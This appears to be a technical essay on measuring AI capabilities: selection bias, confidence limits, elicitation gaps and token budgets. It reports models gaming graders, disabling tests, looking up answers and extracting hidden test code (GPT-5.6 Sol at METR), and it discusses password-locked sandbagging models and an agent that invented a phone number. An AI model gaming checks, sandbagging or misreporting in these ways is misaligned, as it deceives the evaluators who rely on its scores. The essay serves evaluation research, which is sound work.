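Zhang and colleagues use weights instead of picking a single winner because the winner can change from split to split when two procedures are nearly tied, and the usual calculation doesn't account for this uncertainty. In a simulation with two procedures, intervals meant to contain the target value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time in the worst case. With gradual weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

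These weights make SIREN less useful for measuring the best procedure. In the main experiments, each procedure's weight was proportional to e raised to the power of its score, with 42% counted as 0.42. A procedure that scores 42% gets only about 13% more weight than one that scores 30%. The result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, which is at most the best procedure's true rate and may be well below it. SIREN can be set to put more weight on the top-scoring procedure, but this brings back some of the trouble with near ties.

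The main experiments covered 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, two subjects (mathematics and law), two search methods and four search budgets. On mathematics with random search, the best score was on average 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was almost zero. But the reference value was the same kind of weighted average that SIREN uses, so part of the 3.1 points is just the difference between the best procedure and a typical one.

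When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both also correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default procedure in 165 of 176 cases. The pools had more than 1,100 questions and the shortlists had at most ten procedures, so the best score needed little correction for luck. The experiments therefore don't show that SIREN is more accurate in this setting.

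Selection had a bigger effect in a simulation with 500 tasks, in which two systems had equally good procedures but one tried 50 and the other tried three. The system that tried 50 had the higher best score in 94% of trials, while SIREN's estimate for that system was only 0.3 points from the true rate on average.

SIREN's guarantees hold for large samples and treat the finished search and the shortlist as fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work. Evaluators who mainly want a lower bound on A could instead apply the α/K method to the shortlist, using the fresh pool. With ten procedures, 1,251 tasks and a best score of 30%, the limit would be about 3 points below the best score. With a single procedure, it would be about 2 points below, so correcting for ten procedures lowers the limit by only about 1 point.

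### Several limits for one result

Suppose each of 20 procedures attempts its own random sample of 50 tasks. The best procedure solves 21, and all 20 together solve 300 of 1,000. The table shows the 95% lower limits that different methods give. In the rows for a final test, the winner solves about 34.5% of the fresh tasks, which is its shrunken estimate.

| Method | Lower limit | Main assumption |
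|---|---|---|
| Exact limit, no correction | 30.1% | Only one procedure (false here) |
| Final test, 17 of 50 solved | 23.0% | Fresh tasks, used once |
| Final test, 69 of 200 solved | 28.9% | Fresh tasks, used once |
| Exact limit at level α/20 | 23.2% | Evaluators tried only these 20, without tuning them on these tasks |
| All 1,000 attempts pooled | 27.6% | Independent attempts |
| Hierarchical model | 27.9% | True rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points |

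A final test on 50 fresh tasks is no better here than the α/K method, on average. The winner would need to solve at least 18 of them to get a limit above 23.2%, and with a true rate of 34.5% it has about a 46% chance of doing so. With 200 fresh tasks, the final test is clearly better. It is also the only one of these methods that works if nobody knows how many procedures the evaluators tried, or if they designed later procedures after studying earlier failures on the same tasks.

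When tasks are scarce and the evaluators wrote down their procedures in advance, the α/K method is probably best. Pooling can give a higher limit if the procedures have similar true rates and ran on separate tasks, but the evaluators should commit to it before they see the scores, because computing several limits and reporting the highest is another form of selection.

A hierarchical model is useful for estimating the true performance of the best-scoring procedure and for deciding which procedures to test further. Its lower bound is harder to defend to someone who doubts the prior, so the bound is less suitable for a safety claim that others will want to check.

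Evaluators who aren't sure they will have enough fresh tasks can plan to use two methods, each with an error level of 2.5%, and report the higher limit. In this example, the α/K limit would fall from 23.2% to 22.1%, a small loss for the chance of a much higher limit from the final test.

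## Successes that do not show the capability

Every limit in that comparison assumes a perfect scorer. A real scorer may accept a spurious success, an attempt in which the model did not use the capability under test. These successes add to the scoring error, m. Neither fresh tasks nor a stricter confidence limit removes them, so evaluators have to find out how the model succeeded.

### Cheating and remembering

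The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its agent evaluations for cheating. In an overview of the results from 2025, Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automated scorer without doing the intended task. In solution contamination, it finds information that reveals the answer.

In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a known software flaw and prove it by, for example, making a server stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had stopped the server by flooding it with random data, without exploiting the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. Comparing an attempt with the intended solution can expose both tricks. Hidden tests with different values can also catch programs that hard-code the expected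 answers instead of computing them.

Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. GPT-5 solved three of them, and o3 one, by finding the string or a walkthrough online. Rerunning a puzzle without internet access would show whether the model can solve it unaided. But agents also go online for legitimate reasons, most often to install software, so cutting them off may widen the elicitation gap. As a compromise, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes running coding tests fully offline, while letting agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites.

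Memorization is harder to spot, because a model that saw the answer in training may not do anything unusual during the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release history that such a parameter had been added around that time. OpenAI then had another model question three models about each task in up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the original fix when given only the task's identifier.

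Questioning a model about a task can show that it has seen the task, but not that it needed its memory to succeed. METR recommends looking for specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from existing solutions or a high score despite poor reasoning. Another sign is writing out a working solution at once when the task normally takes trial and error. METR does not count an unusually high score as enough evidence by itself. The best check is probably a new, unpublished task of the same kind.

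Whether a success reached by a shortcut should count depends on the claim it is used to support. In response to the objection that finding a shortcut is a skill too, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the setup. Flooding a server with data may be enough for an attacker who only wants to take it offline, but it doesn't show that the model can exploit the server's security flaw. Similarly, looking up an existing fix doesn't show that a model can fix a new bug.

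### Tests that get it wrong in both directions

A model can also pass a faulty test without cheating. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark after an audit suggested that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review based on AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Evaluators can find such cases by writing more tests or asking an engineer to read the accepted fixes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass, but some of these may be correct, since maintainers also care about things like readability.

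Tests can also reject correct work. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

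The 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the 500, so a model could score well below 100% because of the tests. The same faults can also favor a model that remembers the original fix. It will pass a test that requires the name "get_annotation", which other models have to guess. Rejecting correct work only makes a lower bound lower than it needs to be, but accepting spurious successes can make it false.

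### Hints, human help and training

METR's guidelines suggest a way to tell a fair prompt from one that does part of the task. Evaluators may give the model general information, such as the date or how its tools work, because it would help on nearly any task. But if the model fails because it lacks a fact that only one task requires, METR counts the failure as real. A prompt that supplies the fact can therefore produce a spurious success. Rerunning the task without that fact will show how much the model relied on it.

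Help during a run is harder to assess, as the iPhone app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due either to Apple's rules, which require a person for some steps, or to a crash in the software that ran the agent, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. The fifth happened because the agent could not find login credentials it had already been given. After asking for help, it found a key that let it resume checking on Apple's review.

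The experiment shows that an agent can write and submit a simple app that Apple will accept, once people have spent about eight hours setting up its computer and accounts. The help with credentials seems to have come after submission, so it undermines only the stronger claim that the agent could have managed the whole ten days alone. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

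Apple's approval was also a lenient test of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented number only by reading the agent's logs. They recommend recording when, why and how people step in, so that readers can judge how much the agent did by itself. Evaluators could also restart the agent from the point where someone stepped in, this time without help.

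Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because it can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already has. METR wants evaluators to train models in general habits such as following instructions and using tools, but not on solutions to the test tasks. If this general training fixes a failure, the failure was spurious in METR's sense, so the model probably had the ability already. If the score rises much more on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the model may just have learned the development tasks. Evaluators could also give the same training to a model they believe lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the skill probably came from the training.

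A skill taught by fine-tuning counts towards the attainable success rate, A, if the effort budget includes the fine-tuning, but evaluators shouldn't describe it as something the model could already do. The same applies to gains from an elaborate scaffold.

### Why repetition makes it worse

Suppose a model can't do a task, but each attempt has a 1% chance of a spurious success. The chance of at least one spurious success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If evaluators have 50 such tasks and count a task as solved when any of 100 attempts passes, they will credit the model with about 32 of them.

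When a model can't do a task but 1% of its attempts pass anyway, running more attempts leaves the average score at 1% and makes evaluators more confident in that wrong number. If 100 of 10,000 attempts pass, the exact lower confidence limit is 0.84%, although the true success rate is zero. Even consistent success doesn't prove the capability, because a model that remembers the answer may pass every time.

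When users run a model until an answer passes a test, the answer that passes may still be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that if the test sometimes accepts wrong answers, resampling can only reach a limited accuracy, however many attempts are allowed. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the test accepts all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones. The first answer to pass will be correct only about half the time, and allowing more attempts won't change this. When wrong answers carry a penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

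Spurious successes are the greatest problem on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. If 30% of attempts were correct and the test accepted 1% of wrong ones, about 98% of the answers that passed would be correct, but that share falls as correct attempts become rarer. Safety evaluators often care most about the first success at something no model has done before, where even a small rate of spurious successes matters most.

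### Correcting for false positives

If evaluators know how often the scorer accepts failed attempts, they can correct for it. Let p be the true success rate, q the rate at which the scorer accepts attempts, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Let t be the share of real successes that it accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between them, which in this notation is

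q = tp + f(1 − p)

Since t can't be more than 1, q is at most p + f(1 − p). Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f ≤ p(1 − f), so

p ≥ (q − f) / (1 − f)

If the apparent success rate q is 5% and the false positive rate f is 3%, the true success rate is at least 0.02 / 0.97, or 2.1%, which is less than half the apparent rate. If f is as large as q, the bound is zero.

The bound is valid even if the scorer rejects a lot of correct work. If it accepted only 80% of real successes in this example, the true rate would be 2.6%, which is still above the bound. The usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, divides by t − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this becomes unstable when the scorer is bad at telling right from wrong, because the divisor is then close to zero. The lower bound avoids this problem because it divides by 1 − f.

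Evaluators have to estimate both q and f. A simple approach is to compute a lower limit for q and an upper limit for f, each at 97.5% confidence, and put them into the formula. The chance that either limit is wrong is then at most 5%.

Suppose the scorer accepts 50 of 1,000 attempts and 6 of 200 answers known to be wrong. The estimated acceptance rates are again 5% for attempts (q) and 3% for wrong answers (f). But q could be as low as 3.7% and f as high as 6.4%, so the evaluators can't rule out a true success rate of zero. If they tested the scorer on 10,000 wrong answers and it still accepted 3%, the lower bound on the true success rate would rise only to 0.4%. Even if they knew that f was exactly 3%, the bound would be only 0.9%.

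Reading the 50 accepted attempts would be much more efficient. If careful reviewers find that 21 of them are real successes, the exact lower limit for 21 in 1,000 is 1.4%. This is practical when successes are rare, but it relies on the reviewers spotting every spurious success.

When there are too many successes to read, evaluators can use a statistical model to account for scorer errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) simulates 200,000 plausible combinations of the observed rate and the scorer's two error rates. The simulation allows for some errors of each type even if an audit finds none, because a scorer that correctly rejects all of 200 wrong answers could still have an f, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, as high as 1.5%. In one comparison between two conditions, the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

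*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives another interval and a way to narrow it through the choice of audit data. Evaluators who only want the lower bound don't need to estimate t, so they can use only wrong answers in the audit.

All of these methods assume that the scorer makes mistakes as often in the real evaluation as in the audit. A larger audit doesn't make this more likely to be true. A scorer that handles ordinary mistakes well may do much worse when a new model searches for loopholes.

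### What reading transcripts finds

CAISI used AI models to search its transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed every successful case it reported. Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. Attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench data tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, but none succeeded. More recently, all five frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

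CAISI's cheating rates are percentages of all runs, so evaluators could subtract them from the observed success rates. But CAISI calls these rates lower bounds, because its tool may have missed some cases. The remaining score could therefore still be too high to serve as a lower bound on capability, which requires an upper bound on cheating.

Cheating can also be common on some tasks even when the average rate is low. CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks. If all the cheating occurred on three of the 15 tasks, and each task had the same number of runs, the rate on those three would be 24%.

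Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking separately how often cheating occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all of it occurs in failed runs, as with the guesses on Cybench, it has little effect on the score. Their own case study found that faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* lowered scores. In nine of them, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. The rest had ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average chance that a model would succeed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

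This implies that the models succeeded five times in a row on the faulty tasks only about 1.6% of the time on average. However, Kirgis and colleagues developed their search by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed. That is a good way to find correct work that the scorer rejected, but it would probably miss many spurious successes. Evaluators who want a lower bound should start by examining the successes.

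AI reviewers make mistakes too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the error patterns in a transaction agent's conversations. It notes that if such a judge reports no problems, we can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. A reviewer that caught a fifth of all cheating would report a true rate of 1.5% as 0.3%.

CAISI made its AI reviewers more reliable by giving them the intended solutions and combining several models' verdicts. It also began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms later but would never see the cases the reviewers missed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking AI reviewers against human labels on a representative sample.

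### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR had to do this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

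METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

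| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each row is based on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. In the first row, the assumption is that it would have failed, and in the last, that it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out means assuming that it would have done about as well as it did on similar tasks where it didn't cheat.

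METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but the result then depends on how much cheating METR detects, and a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's longest tasks take people about a day.

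Counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for a lower bound. If METR caught every case, this method can only understate how often the model would succeed honestly, so the most defensible figure is 5 hours, the bottom of the first interval. Any cheating that METR missed could make even that figure too high.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

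To find out which row was closest to the truth, METR would need to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to see whether the model could do them without cheating. More runs of the unchanged tasks would not have settled the question. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. After its own review, CAISI rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to say that agents must use the specified flaw, and that taking the server down in any other way counts as a failure.

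## How far the best result can fall short

Even a valid lower bound can be far below the attainable success rate, A. Nobody can measure the elicitation gap directly, because that would require knowing A. But researchers can hide a known skill in a model and test whether elicitation recovers it. They can also measure how much an ordinary model's score rises with a different scaffold or a larger budget. Apart from luck and scoring errors, the earlier procedure's gap was at least as large as that rise.

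### Models with a hidden skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. They trained each model on good answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. Their coding model, for instance, had 7 billion parameters and learned to imitate one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The researchers knew how well each locked model did with the password, so they could measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovered without it.

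Fine-tuning on good worked answers was the most effective method. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered hidden performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model as examples, the locked models did better than that model but often scored far below what they scored with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap nearly disappeared when the examples came from the original strong model, whose style the locked model could easily copy, but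 an outside evaluator wouldn't have those examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without needing examples of them. It recovered most of the skill at coding and at explaining errors, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. This is worrying for safety evaluators because nobody can write good examples for a model whose hidden skill is greater than any person's, and if its visible performance is very poor, rewards may not help either.

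Ordinary under-elicitation may be harder to fix than a password lock, because a real model's failures can depend on context in complicated ways, while a locked model may follow one simple rule. The locked models had also recently practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring out. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. It used only ten models and one team of investigators, so it gives no estimate of how often its methods would work.

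Researchers have since built password locks that are harder to bypass. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model whose training changed both its answers and its internal representations when the password was missing. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it still recovered some of the hidden skill.

Ordinary under-elicitation often happens because an agent lacks a tool or runs out of tokens, not because a skill is hidden. Fine-tuning on worked answers won't show how much the agent would gain from the tool. The score with the password also comes from a single procedure, and a better scaffold might beat it. Experiments with locked models can therefore show which methods recover a hidden skill, but not how large the elicitation gap typically is.

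A large number of failures can be misleading because they may share a cause. If evaluators try 200 prompts on a password-locked model and none contains the password, all 200 may fail for the same reason. A model that deliberately did badly whenever it recognised a test would produce the same pattern, so its failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 200 independent ones.

### One model with two scaffolds

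GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show a large gap in an ordinary model. The table gives all twelve scores and the cost ARC Prize reports for each run.

| Reasoning effort | Neutral harness | Cost | Harness that keeps reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
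| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the neutral harness, Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward, while the other harness also kept Astra's private reasoning and summarised long histories. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the maximum setting, the harnesses differ by 36 points, which is a reasonable minimum for the neutral harness's elicitation gap if the effort budget allows both harnesses.

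With the second harness, Astra scored over 96% at every effort setting, for less money than with the neutral harness. The neutral harness's results alone could have suggested that Astra was close to its limit, since going from medium to high effort added 16 points but the next two steps added only about 5 and 3. Scores with the second harness barely change with effort because they are almost at 100%, so we can't tell from them how Astra would do on harder games.

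OpenAI reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings that roughly tripled its score on the public games also cut the tokens it wrote to about a sixth, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. This is the developer's own account, but it fits ARC Prize's finding that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness on games it solved with both, so a poor scaffold can waste much of a large token budget.

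### More money for unsolved problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions that remain open. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, chose some of the hardest and most interesting for a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so false successes are very unlikely. One model, Astra, solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

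Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Both the larger budgets and the repeated attempts seem to have helped. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, and two of those problems were each solved in only one of three attempts. But Adamczewski and Bloom changed several things at once and didn't attempt every problem equally often, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed.

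A pricing mistake shows how much the score depends on the exact budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the program charged it at about half the real rate, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. In this first run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the official score because it was over the limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been three. The agent was also shown an incorrect remaining budget, so it might have paced its work differently with the right figure.

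Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The smaller figure seems to be based on $300 per problem. Because of the pricing mistake, the official run probably cost closer to $37,000, so Astra solved two and a half times as many problems for between six and eleven times the money.

Lean can check every proof, so making these attempts and keeping the proofs that pass counts as a single procedure under any budget that covers all the attempts. But if a user repeated the whole search, Astra might miss problems 548 and 571.

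The failures are harder to interpret. Epoch completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 problems, 172 in all, and none produced a solution. If Astra could solve a problem one time in five, three attempts would still all fail about half the time. A model may also find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

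Some of the problems were solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from any source, so it doesn't show that Astra could have found the other 12 with more effort.

### Larger token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied larger budgets more systematically at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six models on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. A model could submit many answers during one attempt, and a program summarised older text when the history grew too long. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

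The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that evaluators typically use for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Typical tokens | Tokens allowed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
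| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains also depend on the token budget they are measured from. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but that gain is measured from 1 million tokens, so most of it came at budgets below those evaluators already use.

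Results from small token budgets understate capability much more on cyber tasks. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, but no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped the budget at 10 million, it would have recorded no complete attack by any model, however many times it repeated the test.

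A token cap lowers measured performance most on longer tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The gains were larger for newer models, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may leave a large elicitation gap for this year's.

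### Plotting performance against effort

Evaluators can look for a remaining gap by plotting the success rate against effort, usually with effort on a logarithmic scale. If the curve is still rising at the highest level of effort they tried, the lower bound probably understates what the model can do for anyone able to put in more.

McFadyen and colleagues get a whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long attempts. For each attempt, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. If 200 of 500 attempts have succeeded by 1 million tokens and 230 by 10 million, the curve is at 40% for the smaller budget and 46% for the larger. This takes much less compute than running a separate test at every budget, but as in the Erdős run, an agent that can see its budget might work differently with a smaller one.

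The curve also counts an attempt as a success even if the model later replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. To get the success rates the curve shows, a user would need a way to recognise the right answer.

A curve of the best score so far against the number of procedures tried tends to rise through luck alone, because the best score can never go down. In the earlier example, the curve would look like steady progress even though the procedures are equally good. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring each new top-scoring procedure on separate tasks and plotting only those scores, as long as they don't use those scores to guide the search.

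How effort is measured can also change how it appears to affect scores. Under the neutral harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score mostly rose with the reasoning setting, but the highest score came from the cheapest run. If the scores were plotted against cost, it would look as if spending more made the model worse.

### What a flat curve can mean

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success during that doubling adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single attempt out of 500 can change whether the curve counts as flat.

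Even a clearly flat curve may only show the limit of one method. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts instead of using them all on one, and counted a task as solved if any attempt gave a good enough answer, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain depends on being able to pick the best answer, but the models could produce good answers that one long attempt had missed.

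A test's stopping rule can also flatten its curve. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model received no feedback on correctness, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so those attempts couldn't succeed later in the budget. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have used the remaining tokens better or wasted them.

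On the 32-step network attack, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. To tell a limit of the model from a limit of the method, evaluators have to change the method and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one more explanation, but a procedure they haven't tried might still raise the score.

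### Can the curve predict gains that nobody has found?

Some evaluators hope to forecast what a model could do with more elicitation than anyone has yet tried. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If such trends hold, runs with small token budgets could predict the results of runs with large ones, and AISI is developing methods for this. A more ambitious proposal is to fit trends to all the money and staff time spent on elicitation, and to check old forecasts against what people later achieved. Evaluators could then estimate the probability that a model will cross some threshold, without having to prove that every future technique will fail.

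Past improvements could help calibrate such a forecast. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that matching the improvement from a technique such as better prompts or tools would typically have required 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers the techniques and models of its time.

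Sceptics object that a trend in one kind of effort can only predict the effect of more of that kind. Astra's scores under the neutral harness didn't indicate that keeping its reasoning would add 36 points. Similarly, a flat curve over hundreds of prompts wouldn't predict that a single worked example could bring out most of a hidden skill. On this view, the largest gains come from changes of method, which the curve doesn't cover.

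The sceptics seem right about new methods, but forecasts of what the same method would achieve with a larger budget are more promising, partly because evaluators can test them. They could predict the success rate at 50 million tokens from runs that stopped at 2.5 million, then do the longer runs on a few models to see how far off they were. For new methods, the nearest equivalent is to run an old model with scaffolds invented after its release and measure how far its best result at the time fell short.

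## What a record without any success supports

To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer usually reports that evaluators tried a task many times and the model never succeeded. This evidence is simpler than a forecast of how far the model might go with more effort, but it gives no lower bound above zero. It does give an upper limit on the success rate of the evaluators' procedure, and with further assumptions it may support claims about longer tasks and more determined users.

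### The upper limit after n failures

If a procedure has a true success rate of p, then n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A record of n attempts without a success supports an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the rate were above this limit, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit is the counterpart of the exact lower limit that evaluators compute from observed successes. Beyond about 30 attempts, it is close to 3/n.

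| Failures, with no success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

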